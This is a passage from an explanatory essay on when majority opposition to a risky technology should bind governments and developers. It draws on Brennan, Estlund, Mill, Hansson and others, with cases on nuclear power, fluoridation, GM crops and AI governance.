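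The principle concerns how people reach a decision, so a wrong answer does not by itself show incompetence. Residents who had read the safety study and found grounds to doubt it could meet the principle even if their figure was a hundred times too high, but residents who took that figure from a film would not. An Austrian who voted against the Zwentendorf reactor only to get rid of Chancellor Kreisky was like a juror who convicts without listening to the evidence.

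But Brennan holds bureaucrats and ministers to the same standard, so this is not an argument for specialists as such. The scientists who used studies of clay soil to predict contamination on Cumbria's peat would have to show that they had taken adequate care. The cautious residents would pass any fair test, because they know the facts and have thought about them. Training in engineering doesn't make someone better at judging how bad an irreversible loss is.

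Brennan concedes that reasonable people would disagree about what a voter exam should cover. Someone who knows nothing about the candidates but follows a well-informed sister may vote competently and still fail. *Finding the Epistocrats* (2022) argues that an exam also cannot test whether a voter is motivated to vote morally. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* proposes a different remedy, in which political parties offer only sound policies so that voters can easily meet their obligations. Oregon's rule on nuclear plants works a little like this, because voters consider only plants that the siting council has approved, but they can still reject a safe plant for a bad reason.

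### From knowledge to authority

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) argues that being right does not by itself entitle experts to decide. He accepts that political questions can have correct answers and that some people know them better than others, but he calls the inference that those people should therefore rule the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis, which Estlund argues knowledge alone cannot provide.

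His reason is that people may fail to recognise who the experts are. For example, if knowing the true religion gave its followers a right to rule, they could rule over everyone who sincerely doubted it. Estlund therefore requires that power be justified in a way all "qualified" points of view could accept. These include many mistaken views but not crazy or vicious ones. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he applied this test to giving economists more votes. Economists might share an unnoticed bias, just as earlier educated groups had biases of race, class and sex. Estlund thinks the proposal fails if a citizen could reasonably suspect this, even without proof.

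The economist Bryan Caplan disagreed, replying in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability* (2006) that "because I know best" is a far more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us".

Estlund's case for democracy also depends on its ability to make better decisions than chance would. If an equal chance to influence the outcome were all that mattered, a coin toss would be as fair as an election and much cheaper. People reject the coin because they expect a vote to reflect some intelligence. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because trials tend to find the truth and every reasonable person can see that they do. Similarly, a tax law can bind someone it charges unjustly if parliament passed it after open debate in a system that does better than chance. Estlund calls this view "epistemic proceduralism".

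Brennan answers that he is not promoting experts, because denying incompetent people power over others does not put anyone else in charge. The reply is fair as far as it goes, but somebody still has to decide who is incompetent, and reasonable people will dispute that as well. Brennan accepts this but argues that excluding incompetent people would still be less unjust than subjecting everyone to their decisions.

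Estlund's argument supports referendums less than campaigners might hope, because a parliament can delegate decisions to experts. A nuclear regulator's authority comes from the statute that created it, not from its engineers' expertise. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-designed representative democracy already amounts to rule by a particularly competent group of citizens, and that the usual objections to such rule do not apply to it. If parliament had told a regulator to approve any plant whose benefits exceed its expected losses, the regulator could approve this one despite the objections of both sets of residents. The cautious residents' complaint would then be with parliament, for giving irreversible losses no extra weight.

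### What large and diverse groups know

Estlund grants that a few knowledgeable people might decide more accurately than any democracy, but the political theorist Hélène Landemore disagrees. In her 2013 book *Democratic Reason*, she argues that a large group of ordinary people can outperform a few clever ones because its members think in different ways. For example, she cites the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a juror who grew up in a slum casts doubt on the prosecution's account of a stabbing because he knows how people use a switchblade.

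Landemore also relies on Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 theorem that, under certain conditions, a random group of problem-solvers does better than a group of the best individuals. The best tend to think alike and get stuck at the same point, whereas a varied group probably includes someone who can see the next step. In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the theorem follows almost trivially from its assumptions. The assumptions also require everyone to want the same thing and to recognise an improvement when someone proposes it.

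The mistaken residents meet that requirement because they and the experts are trying to estimate the same chance. A resident who knows that the site floods could improve the estimate, which is a reason to ask these residents how they reached 1 in 1,000. But the theorem doesn't cover the cautious residents' disagreement with the experts, which is about what to want.

Voting can also pool knowledge. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if 1,001 voters judge independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time, but if each has a 45% chance, the majority is right less than 0.1% of the time. Voters who share the same vivid fear of a rare accident may well be less than 50% likely to judge its chance correctly. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, considers the obstacles to applying the theorem to democracy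 fatal and claims only a modest advantage for democracy, which comes from discussion.

Another argument, the "miracle of aggregation", is that ignorant people's votes cancel out. Suppose that 98,000 of 100,000 voters choose at random and the other 2,000 know the right answer. The random votes split almost evenly, so the 2,000 decide. But if the 98,000 favour the wrong answer by just 52 to 48, the wrong answer wins by 50,960 to 49,040. Brennan reports that most theorists now think such models do not fit real democracies. Fluoridation campaigns suggest why, since voters who could not tell which experts to believe tended to choose the same side.

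Poor scores on knowledge tests don't show that lay voters are incapable of good decisions. Estlund points out that parents also score poorly when pollsters ask them about important matters in raising children, but it would be rash to infer that they can't make good decisions as parents. The weak link between science quiz scores and attitudes to technology is another reason to be cautious about inferring poor judgment from low scores.

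### Dividing the work between citizens and specialists

If specialists know more about facts but nobody knows more about values, governments could divide the work. The philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes that citizens choose society's aims and legislators find the means. *Values Only Voting* (2017), a post by Brennan on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, explains that the typical citizen can think sensibly about aims but would have to become an expert in sociology, economics and political science to know the best means. Christiano's *Democracy, Public Equality and Modern State* (2015) grounds democracy in public equality, the idea that people should be able to see that their society treats them as equals. Citizens can have an equal say over aims even if some know less than others about means.

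For the plant, citizens would decide how much weight to give an irreversible loss, and specialists would estimate its probability. The residents who are mistaken about that probability would not get their way, because the estimate is not theirs to make, but the cautious residents would if a majority agreed with them.

Real disputes fit this scheme less neatly. Some people object to the means. Opponents of embryonic stem cell research, for example, shared the aim of curing diabetes. Stated aims can also be too vague to settle anything. Members of the South Korean panel gave very high scores to both safety and a stable electricity supply, and engineers could not have worked out from those scores whether to finish the two reactors. Much political argument is also about means. Brown (2013), in *The Democratic Control of the Scientific Control of Politics*, observes that Americans arguing over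 health care in 2009 and 2010 mostly disagreed about how much the reforms would cost and how many more people would get care.

Citizens may also need specialists to show them what their aims imply. Suppose refusing the plant would keep a coal-fired one running, and its smoke kills one person a year. The study of Germany's phase-out put the value of a life at about 7.6 million. Death is as irreversible as any accident, so if the cautious residents apply their hundredfold weight to it, refusing costs 760 million a year, far more than the 50 million they expect to lose by building. They should then support the plant, unless their real fear is a single disaster that destroys a whole community. That concern would also be legitimate, but they might not have recognized it until someone showed them the coal figures.

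The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans divide a decision into phases. In the technical phase, people with relevant expertise establish how the world works, and in the political phase citizens decide what to do about it. Evans and Plows, in *Discriminating Citizens*, distinguish experts, who may have no scientific qualifications, from citizens, who know only what everyday life has taught them. By this definition, a physicist giving an opinion on embryos is a citizen, while Cumbrian sheep farmers and the American patients who challenged the design of AIDS drug trials belong in the technical phase because of what they know.

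Collins and Evans also describe degrees of expertise. People with "contributory" expertise can do the work of a field, and those with "interactional" expertise can discuss it intelligently with those who do. People with neither can still judge specialists from ordinary experience of organisations, by noticing inconsistencies or asking who benefits from a claim. People near Sellafield could also draw on local experience of its accidents and alarms. Such judgements can be shrewd, but they are mostly about the institution. The mistaken residents may learn from them that the company hides its faults, but not whether the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

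Evans and Plows use the distinction to criticise Britain's GM Nation? debate. They argue that the unrepresentative turnout at its open meetings hardly mattered if the aim was to gather arguments from people with relevant knowledge, but mattered a great deal if the aim was to show what ordinary citizens thought. They consider both aims worthwhile but doubt that one forum can serve both, and they favour citizen juries for finding out what ordinary citizens think.

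In 2003 Brian Wynne, who had interviewed the Cumbrian farmers, objected that choosing which question the experts should answer is a political choice, made before the technical phase begins. Britain's GM crop trials, for example, measured weeds but not contamination. This is a good reason to let citizens help frame the questions, as the GM debate's organisers did, but not to decide the answers by vote.

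### Tutored representatives

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, asked who should set the priorities of scientific research. Kitcher (2007), in *Scientific Research*, finds it inadequate to leave the matter to scientists or to the market, and looks for a democratic method that avoids "a tyranny of ignorance". The physicist David Goodstein's review in American Scientist (2002) sets out the four arrangements that Kitcher compared in a 2001 book:

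- Internal elitism: scientists alone decide.
- External elitism: scientists decide together with those who pay for research, as they do now.
- Vulgar democracy: priority goes to the projects that most people are believed to favour, however little they know about them.
- Enlightened democracy: representatives of every part of society decide after scientists have tutored them.

Kitcher's ideal of "well-ordered science" extends the last of these. Imaginary representatives begin with their own preferences and learn from scientists what each line of research might achieve. They then listen to one another, revise their wishes to account for other people's needs, and look for a consensus. Research is well ordered if it matches what they would choose. Kitcher uses this ideal to criticise the neglect of poor countries' illnesses. By one estimate, a tenth of health research spending goes on the diseases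 that cause nine-tenths of the world's burden of illness.

Goodstein, who had spent a career explaining science to lay people, doubted that tutoring would work. He also recalled the physicist Richard Feynman's view that an important problem is one whose solution unexpectedly clarifies others. Some scientists have a talent for finding such problems, and Goodstein wrote that "Democracy has nothing to do with it." This argument is persuasive for research that affects few people outside the laboratory, but it has little bearing on whether to build a plant, because residents would bear the consequences of a bad choice and the scientists might not.

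Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, objects more fundamentally that the usual reasons for democracy do not apply to a deliberation that never takes place. One reason is that taking part in politics may improve people's characters, which an imaginary discussion cannot do. Another is that real votes may tend to produce good policies. Ideal deliberators would choose better ones, but nobody is good at predicting what they would decide. Keren adds that if officials could predict it, they could govern the whole state that way and stop holding elections.

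Keren argues that equality does not support the ideal either. People with equal rights may spend their own money on research that a majority would reject. Scientists who devote their lives to a question with no practical use also have more at stake in it than anyone else. Keren still sees a modest role for imaginary deliberation as a warning. Someone who finds that an informed public would probably reject their priorities has a reason to check whose interests they have overlooked.

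Larroulet Philippi (2019), in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, thinks we cannot even predict what Kitcher's imagined discussion would conclude. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people who do not know their own place in society choosing principles of justice from a short list, and scholars still dispute what they would choose. Kitcher's representatives, by contrast, speak for every perspective in humanity, including those of people not yet born, and must produce a complete list of research projects. Kitcher did not want anyone to hold the discussion either, and thought a population-wide imitation of it would probably be "an extraordinarily bad idea".

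These objections do not apply to a real citizen panel. Nobody had to guess what the South Korean panel would decide, because its members met and decided. Tutoring of this kind should bring the mistaken residents' estimates closer to 1 in 100,000, provided they trust the tutors. It would give the cautious residents no new reason to change their estimates, though hearing from people who need the electricity might change how much weight they give the risk.

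### How much evidence is enough?

Sunstein, Christiano, and Collins and Evans all need experts who can supply the facts without settling questions of value. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that experts cannot do this. No evidence puts a hypothesis beyond all doubt, so scientists who accept one have judged the evidence strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kitcher adopted the argument in a 2011 book, according to Brown's review, *Science in a Democratic Society*, although Kitcher also held that nobody is an expert on values.

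Two careful scientists can agree on the evidence and still disagree about whether a chemical is safe enough, because they judge the possible mistakes differently. Let p be the probability that the chemical is harmful, A how bad it would be to restrict it if it is safe, and B how bad it would be to allow it if it is harmful. Allowing it is the better choice only if p × B is less than (1 − p) × A, which means that p must be below A / (A + B). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the limit is 50%. If allowing a harmful chemical is 99 times worse, the limit is 1%. So if the evidence leaves a 5% probability of harm, a scientist who thinks the mistakes are equally bad will call the chemical safe enough, and one who thinks allowing a harmful chemical is 99 times worse will not.

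The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report the 5% and let others decide. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports 5% has accepted the hypothesis that 5% is the right figure. Jeffrey's advice is still worth following, because a reported probability, with its margin of error, leaves much less of the value judgement to the scientist than the word "safe" does.

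Some of these judgements are made too early for any report to reveal. In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas described how three examinations of the same slides of rat liver, over about 12 years, produced different tumour counts. The rats had eaten dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. When a slide is borderline, a pathologist who counts it as cancer may contribute to excessive regulation, and one who doesn't may miss a danger to people. A government official who later reads the total cannot see these choices.

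In the 2013 paper, Brown concludes from such cases that science cannot claim both authority over public decisions and freedom from public accountability. Citizens can tolerate an institution with that authority if it answers to them, and they can leave alone a private body that answers to nobody if it has no such authority. Brown agrees that policy needs expert inquiry and does not want votes to replace evidence. He proposes a "democratic technocracy" in which scientists who advise governments must disclose their value judgements, accept public scrutiny of them and represent the public as other officials do. The public would also take part in the inquiry where a subject is not too technical.

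The experts' figure for the plant, assumed correct so far, may be wrong. They had to decide which kinds of accident to include and what to do where records were missing. The Reactor Safety Study understated the uncertainty in its figures, and these experts may have done the same. An official might therefore give the residents' 1 in 1,000 a 5% chance of being correct and the experts' 1 in 100,000 a 95% chance. The average chance of an accident is then about 1 in 17,000 and the expected loss about 3 million a year, still well below the 20 million gain. Refusing the plant becomes the better choice only if the official gives the residents' figure at least a 39% chance of being correct, so ordinary doubt about experts does not justify refusing it.

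Doubt about the experts' estimate matters much more to people who already give the loss some extra weight. Suppose a resident counts an irreversible loss as ten times worse than its price, a tenth of the weight the cautious residents give it. If the experts' figure is certain, this resident's weighted expected loss is 5 million, and they accept the plant. If there is a 5% chance that the experts are wrong by a factor of a hundred, it rises to about 30 million, and they refuse. An agency that published only the 1 in 100,000 estimate would withhold a fact that could change this resident's mind.

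## When majority opposition should bind a developer

Suppose the agency publishes an honest range for the chance of an accident at the hypothetical plant, and most residents still oppose it. No law forbids the company to build. Someone who thinks the residents' opposition should bind the company could be making any of three claims:

- The government may stop the company, so it would do no wrong by refusing a permit.
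- The government must stop the company, so it would wrong the residents by granting one.
- The company should give up the plant of its own accord, whatever the government allows.

Whether a government may refuse a project, whether it must, and whether the developer should withdraw are separate questions. A council that dislikes the traffic a data centre would bring may refuse or accept the project, but it must refuse once voters have rejected the project under a rule like Grove City's. In 2004 Bayer gave up its GM maize in Britain although ministers had accepted it. Opponents thought a company should do this, but Bayer's reason was financial. A public body that is itself the developer, such as a city that fluoridates its water, has the duties of both a government and a developer.

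### What a poll can do

A poll cannot create any of these duties by itself. The sponsor chooses the question and the date, and no law gives the respondents power to decide. The share of Britons opposed to GM food fell by 20 points in six months of 2003, so a company that obeyed polls would have to keep changing its plans. Before an authorised vote, the law fixes who can take part, the question and how many votes are enough. Taiwan's government therefore owes the 7.4 million people who voted on nuclear power in November something that it would not owe the respondents to a survey with the same result.

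Polls also tend to leave out costs. A commenter on *Technocracy vs populism* (freedomandutility, 2021), a post on an online forum for effective altruists, cited a Reuters poll in which nearly 70% of Americans wanted aggressive action on climate change, but only a third would support a tax of $100 a year to help.

A poll can be evidence of whether a developer has met a duty that exists for another reason. If a company needs residents' agreement before it endangers them with a plant, a sound survey with 70% opposed shows that it does not have that agreement. The government's right to intervene depends on what the plant would do to people, so legislators can act without a poll.

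### Disapproval and imposed risk

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force or social pressure against a person only to prevent harm to others, not because the majority thinks the person's conduct foolish or wicked. Mill worried about the "tyranny of the majority" because the people who hold power in a democracy are not always the ones subject to it.

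Mill considered a mostly Muslim country that bans pork, where the majority sincerely finds eating it revolting and believes that God forbids it. For Mill, the only good objection to the ban is that the public has no business interfering with personal tastes. He thought a person's attachment to their own opinion deserves respect, but someone else's offence at it deserves no more than a thief's desire for a purse. On this view, disgust at a neighbour's GM tomatoes should carry no weight, however many people share it.

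Mill held that "a definite risk of damage" to someone else moves an action from the sphere of liberty to that of morality or law. He also trusted majorities more on such questions, because people are judging how conduct would affect themselves. When they judge how others should live, he thought them as likely to be wrong as right.

By Mill's reasoning, opposition to a nearby reactor deserves more weight than distaste for someone else's food, because the reactor could affect the people who object. But Mill assumed that people can tell how an action would affect them, which is doubtful when the harm is a rare accident or an invisible dose of radiation. His confidence in majorities therefore applies best to opposition that people maintain after hearing the evidence.

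Harm to others can justify interference, but it does not always do so. Mill pointed out that whoever wins a competitive examination harms the other candidates, and that society intervenes only against fraud, treachery or force. A driver who loses a job to a self-driving truck is in much the same position. Mill also thought that society may regulate trade, and that the case against regulating it depends on the results. A government may therefore slow the adoption of the trucks to protect drivers, but on Mill's view their losses alone do not oblige it to.

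### Imposing a risk without consent

The harm principle covers when a government may step in, but a developer also needs to know when it may go ahead despite objections. A rule that nobody may endanger anyone without consent would forbid driving a car. In its description of a research project on the subject, Stockholm University traces the difficulty to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who treated rights as absolute and the right against a risk as equal in strength to the right against the harm itself. Since almost every action carries some risk to someone, people could then do almost nothing.

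The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson denied that rights are absolute. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, explains her view with a case in which a neighbour suddenly needs a little of a drug you own to stay alive while you are on holiday. The neighbour may take it but owes you compensation, which shows that the drug was still yours. Taking it would be wrong if the neighbour wanted it only for mild pleasure, or if you needed it to live yourself. Thomson concluded that people may infringe a right when the good they do sufficiently outweighs the burden on its holder.

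Thomson did not think people have a general right against risk. McCarthy argues that they do, and that Thomson's own account shows why such a right would not stop people from acting. The burden of a risk is roughly the harm multiplied by its probability, so a modest benefit is enough to justify ordinary driving, while exposing someone to intense radiation would normally be wrong whatever the benefit.

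One objection compares taking a Sunday drive past a man's house with playing Russian roulette on him with a million-chamber gun. Both give him a one-in-a-million chance of death and bring the driver or player the same pleasure, yet only the game seems wrong. McCarthy answers that the theory can also consider intentions. Developers usually foresee a danger without intending the harm, so this refinement does not make their conduct wrong.

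The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson demands more of people who impose risks. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), he objects to weighing one person's gains against another's losses. In one of his examples, a factory has a gas leak, and the only competent repairman would have a 90% chance of dying if he went in. Venting the gas instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of death. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if he goes in and 10 if he does not, but Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send him.

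Hansson starts from a right not to face risks from other people's actions, and asks what could override it. Requiring everyone's actual consent will not work, because you could veto a stranger's car and the stranger could veto your coal fire. He builds up an alternative in steps:

1. The person at risk must gain more than they stand to lose. This still rules out most traffic, since a stranger's driving does nothing for you.
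2. People may exchange the same risk. You accept other drivers because they accept you.
3. People may exchange different risks. You live near a factory whose products you never use, while its customers live near the factory that supplies you.
4. The exchange must be fair. Otherwise one class could do all the dangerous work and be only slightly better off than outside society.

Hansson's final rule allows a risk only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the advantage of the person who bears it.

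The plant yields 20 million a year. Its neighbours receive 0.2 million of that, but their expected loss is 0.5 million. McCarthy's version of Thomson's view might allow the plant, because the total gain is 40 times the neighbours' expected loss and the company would compensate people after an accident. Hansson's rule forbids it unless the neighbours gain enough from other parts of the system or the company pays them at least 0.3 million a year. Hansson's answer is better here. An accident would cost 50 billion, which is 2,500 years of the plant's gains, so a promise to pay afterwards is nearly worthless without insurance, and if a disaster killed everyone, there would be nobody to compensate.

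Neither theory gives a majority special authority, since one objector has the same right against risk as a thousand. But people disagree about what makes an exchange of risks fair, and a vote is a defensible way to settle the disagreement. Majority opposition therefore has the most force when the people who would bear a risk have judged its terms unfair.

### Opting out, and the people who want the technology

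Much of this difficulty disappears if people can decline the risk. Mill discussed the sale of poisons, which can be used for murder but also have legitimate uses. He thought a government could require warning labels without violating anyone's liberty, because any buyer would want to know that a product is poisonous, but that requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase would go too far. For GM food on a shop shelf or an ordinary chatbot, majority opposition likewise supports clear labels and a choice of alternatives, but not a ban, which on Mill's view infringes buyers' liberty more than sellers'.

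An opt-out counts only if people can afford it. A household can filter out fluoride and a shopper can buy organic food, but both cost money. Nobody can opt out of an economy that AI has changed, or of superintelligence that its developer has lost control of.

A ban also deprives the minority who would benefit. If the technology endangers nobody else, their claim to it should normally outweigh the majority's dislike. If it endangers others, its benefits must outweigh the burden on them. McCarthy raises the possibility that at least one person must also gain more than any single person at risk would lose. A life-saving medicine could pass that test, but a slight convenience for millions could not if it put a few people in grave danger.

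Refusing a technology can be harmful too. Where coal plants replace a reactor, the voters who closed it have exposed other people to smoke, so they need a justification just as the reactor's owner did. Failing to fund a possible cure is different, because it leaves patients no worse off than they were. Banning a treatment that doctor and patient both want falls between these cases, because the majority is actively blocking it. A majority that refuses a technology should therefore try to protect the people who lose out as a result, for example by paying for dental care in a town that has rejected fluoride.

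### People abroad and people not yet born

A majority within one town or country may be a small part of the people a technology affects. The all-affected principle holds that everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought the principle was probably the best general rule for deciding whom to include in a democracy. Dahl also saw how far it could extend, since a friend in Latin America had suggested, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections.

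The political theorist Robert Goodin went further in 2007, arguing that everyone should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might possibly affect them. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), he explains why countries have tied the vote to territory. People who live near one another usually deal with each other often, on many matters and with serious consequences, so it makes sense for them to decide together. But distance was only a rough guide to those dealings, and globalisation has made it a worse one. He concludes that foreigners regularly affected by a country's laws should have a say, at least on those laws.

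If everyone affected by a technology should share in decisions about it, no American majority could settle the future of superintelligence for everyone else, since about 4% of the world's people live in the United States. The same principle can also weaken the case for a ban. Europeans who oppose GM crops would have to share the decision with farmers in Africa who might want to grow them and sell them in Europe.

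Goodin notes that the all-affected principle determines who should vote on a matter but not which matters should go to a vote, so it cannot show that majority opposition binds a developer. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's broad reading of the principle is the only coherent one, but that it makes the principle useless for drawing the boundaries of an electorate. A narrower rule would give a say only to people subject to a law. It would exclude a foreigner who is endangered by an American machine but has no duty to obey American law. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) think this rule works best as one part of the all-affected principle (*Enfranchising all subjected*).

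Fung and Gray describe weaker forms of influence that would be easier to arrange than a global referendum. People could have a right to speak, or a decision-maker could have a duty to review the effects on them. Some versions of the principle apply to companies as well as governments, and give more influence to people with more at stake. An AI company could publish an assessment of the dangers its systems pose abroad and answer objections to it, even though it could not organise a global referendum.

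Future people cannot vote or object. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, denies that we can affect people several generations after us, so the all affected principle would not require us to include them. One argument for this is that a decision to build nuclear reactors changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people alive in 300 years would otherwise never have existed. Even if that is right, a leaking waste store would make somebody ill, and that is a reason to build it well, whoever that person is. Future people may also benefit from a technology, so today's opponents cannot claim to speak for them, but opponents can at least try to leave them a choice.

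### Deciding before anyone knows the effects

Reversing a choice about a technology is harder than it sounds. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes David Collingridge's 1980 explanation. While a technology is new, society could easily control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that control takes legal authority and political support as well as technical skill.

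The view that only well-informed opposition should count has a timing problem. Few people are well informed about a technology at first, and by the time many are, jobs and investments depend on it. A government that waits for settled opposition before taking any action favours the developer, who can keep building in the meantime.

Collingridge preferred technologies whose faults show up quickly and cost little to fix. He warned against long lead times, very large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, and cited nuclear power as one example of an inflexible technology. He also wanted rival interest groups to share power, each with a veto, but Hansson expected universal vetoes to end in stalemate. A veto does less damage if it covers only the next small step, because people can soon reconsider a refusal.

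Small steps can also change what a cautious person should accept. Suppose a technology is worth 100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it is harmful, and there is a 10% chance that it is harmful. Full deployment has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so a cautious person should reject it. If a harmless trial costing 5 would reveal whether the technology is safe, the same person should accept the trial, because deploying only if the technology is safe has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85. This works only if the trial reveals the harm, which a short trial would not do for an illness that takes 20 years to appear.

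Some steps in AI development may be impossible to undo. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. It rates the political influence of AI companies as reversible, but the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to undo. Training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it might take only a few, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. Nobody can identify the point of no return in advance.

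Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt, but the paper recommends much milder measures, including tracking chips and requiring companies to report what their models can do. There is a good case for these measures because they cost little compared with a halt and governments could drop them later. The case for a halt based on a hidden point of no return is weaker, because people can imagine such a point for almost any technology. It needs separate evidence that AI is likely to reach one.

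### Whether majority support licenses a developer

Barnett also warns that people may come to depend on AI so much that they oppose any restraint. Majority support for a dangerous technology would not entitle its developer to build it, because each person at risk has a claim not to be endangered that others cannot waive. The majority of the South Korean panel, for example, could not consent for the people living beside the reactors.

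Majority support still matters because a fair vote can authorise a government to distribute a risk along with the benefits. Most countries justify roads and airports this way. But the terms must also be fair to the minority, and the vote does not prove that they are.

Opposition expressed through an authorised vote needs less justification than approval does, because a developer who loses the vote usually gives up an opportunity, while a person exposed to danger may die. Both Oregon's law on nuclear plants and the Statement on Superintelligence make it easier for the public to block a technology than to approve one.

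This asymmetry depends on refusal leaving people about as safe as they were, so it is weaker when, for example, a rejected nuclear reactor would be replaced by coal. It does not apply to a product that endangers only its willing users. The developer of such a product does not need a majority's permission, and a majority's dislike of the product is no reason to stop.

### What a developer owes when the law lags behind

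A company can act legally and still do wrong. Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that people can hurt others, or show them too little consideration, without violating their legal rights, and that someone who does so may be "punished by opinion though not by law".

The developer is also badly placed to judge its own case. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) proposes identifying who is exposed to a risk, who benefits and who decides, then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. The leaders of an AI company decide how fast to build and stand to profit, while people who own no shares and never use the product bear some of the danger. Opposition from those people is useful evidence because they do not share the company's interest in going ahead.

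Suppose most people have opposed a risky technology for several years, they have heard the arguments on both sides, and the legislature has not acted. The developer then has several duties, and the earlier ones on this list are harder to excuse:

1. Publish what it knows about the risk, including the uncertainty.
2. Argue its case honestly, without trying to prevent a public decision.
3. Arrange insurance or payments for the people it endangers.
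4. Postpone steps that nobody could reverse, so that legislators can still make a choice.
5. Stop altogether if the danger is grave, people cannot avoid it and no fair terms are available.

How far the legislature's inaction excuses a developer depends on the reason for it. If elected representatives debated a ban and rejected it, the developer can fairly say that a legitimate body has decided. If they never considered the question, the developer can't infer anything from their silence.

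Developers often object that if they stopped, a less careful rival would carry on. Suppose a careful company has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and its rival a 5% chance. If only one of them will build, the public is safer with the careful company. But if both build and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%, compared with 5% if the careful company stays out. The objection therefore holds only if the company takes the rival's place or makes the rival safer, and the company should have to show evidence that it does. A company that believes this argument also has a strong reason to ask for a law that binds both companies.

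These duties should not extend to every unpopular business. A developer owes such restraint to people it puts at risk, but not to people who merely dislike its work. Mill feared the pressure of public opinion as much as oppressive laws, because it reaches further into private life and is harder to escape.

### Six questions

Six questions bring these considerations together. They are a synthesis of the arguments, not an established test that courts or regulators use.

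1. Does the technology impose a risk on people who cannot easily avoid it?
2. Does the opposition survive good information?
3. Did people express it through an authorised procedure?
4. Who bears the cost of refusal?
5. Can people reverse the decision, whichever way it goes?
6. Do individual rights stand against what the majority wants?

If the answer to the question about imposed risk is no, majority opposition should rarely bind anyone. If it is yes, the government may intervene, and normally must if an authorised vote calls for it. A serious violation of someone's rights can override the vote. The other answers affect how strict a restriction should be and how long it should last. Two people could agree on all six answers and still disagree about the result, because the list includes no method for weighing them.

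| Case | Imposed risk? | Survives information? | Authorised procedure? | Who bears the cost of refusal? | Reversible? | Individual rights at stake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water fluoridation | Yes, unless people filter their water | Unclear; voters heard rival experts | Yes, local referendums | Children who seldom see a dentist | Yes, but decayed teeth do not recover | Consent to treatment, which supports opponents |
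| Nuclear power | Yes, including across borders | Varies with accidents and energy prices | Yes, though Sweden's vote was advisory | People who breathe coal smoke | Hardly, after a plant opens or closes | Owners' claims to compensation |
| South Korean panel | Yes, for people nearby | Opponents of the two reactors remained a minority | Advisory, and the cabinet followed it | Taxpayers and electricity users | A pause is; cancellation hardly | Neighbours' claims against the risk |
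| GM crops | Not for labelled food; partly for planting | Partly; some British groups grew more worried | Yes in Switzerland; Britain's debate was advisory | Farmers, perhaps including some abroad | Fairly easily for maize, slowly for oilseed rape | Buyers' freedom to choose |
| Embryonic stem cells | Not on opponents; disputed for embryos | Moral objections often do | Yes, but most US state votes favoured research | Patients | Funding is; destroying an embryo is not | The embryo's, if it has any |
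| Artificial intelligence | Yes for loss of control; little for optional products | Few polls have tested it | Not for AI itself; yes for data centres | People who would gain from faster progress | A pause is; a dangerous model may not be | Users' freedom to choose |

### Where the answers conflict

The case for letting majority opposition bind AI developers is mixed. People cannot avoid the risk of losing control of AI, and the worst mistakes may be permanent, which favours restraint. But no authorised vote has ordered a slowdown, and few of the polls gave respondents arguments on both sides. In one post, freedomandutility suggested relying more on public opinion when uncertainty is high and more on experts when the options differ greatly in value, but conceded that these rules conflict for threats to human survival. The tentative answer was that experts should try to persuade the public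 directly.

Relying on persuasion alone would leave companies to decide in the meantime. A government may restrain advanced AI now because of the danger, though poll results do not oblige it to. It should also give people a formal way to decide, and take the easy steps that keep a later halt possible. Until people have that, developers have a duty to disclose risks and delay irreversible steps. Local votes on data centres should bind the companies that want to build in those towns, but should not be treated as votes on AI itself.

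Using nuclear power and giving it up both carry risks. A vote against new reactors should normally bind the government for a limited period, since it can build other sources of power in the meantime. A vote to close working reactors needs more scrutiny, because coal may replace them at once and the closure is hard to undo. Voters should know what would replace the lost electricity. Owners who invested under a valid permit have a claim to compensation, and in 2021 Germany agreed to pay its nuclear operators about €2.4 billion. But that claim doesn't justify keeping a dangerous plant open.

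The children who would lose most if a town refused fluoridation cannot vote in its referendum. The refusal should still bind the council, because the town can protect those children in other ways and the water reaches everyone. If the town does nothing else for their teeth, the case for respecting the vote is much weaker. This reasoning won't satisfy people who think each person must consent to treatment, because they don't believe any referendum can settle the matter.

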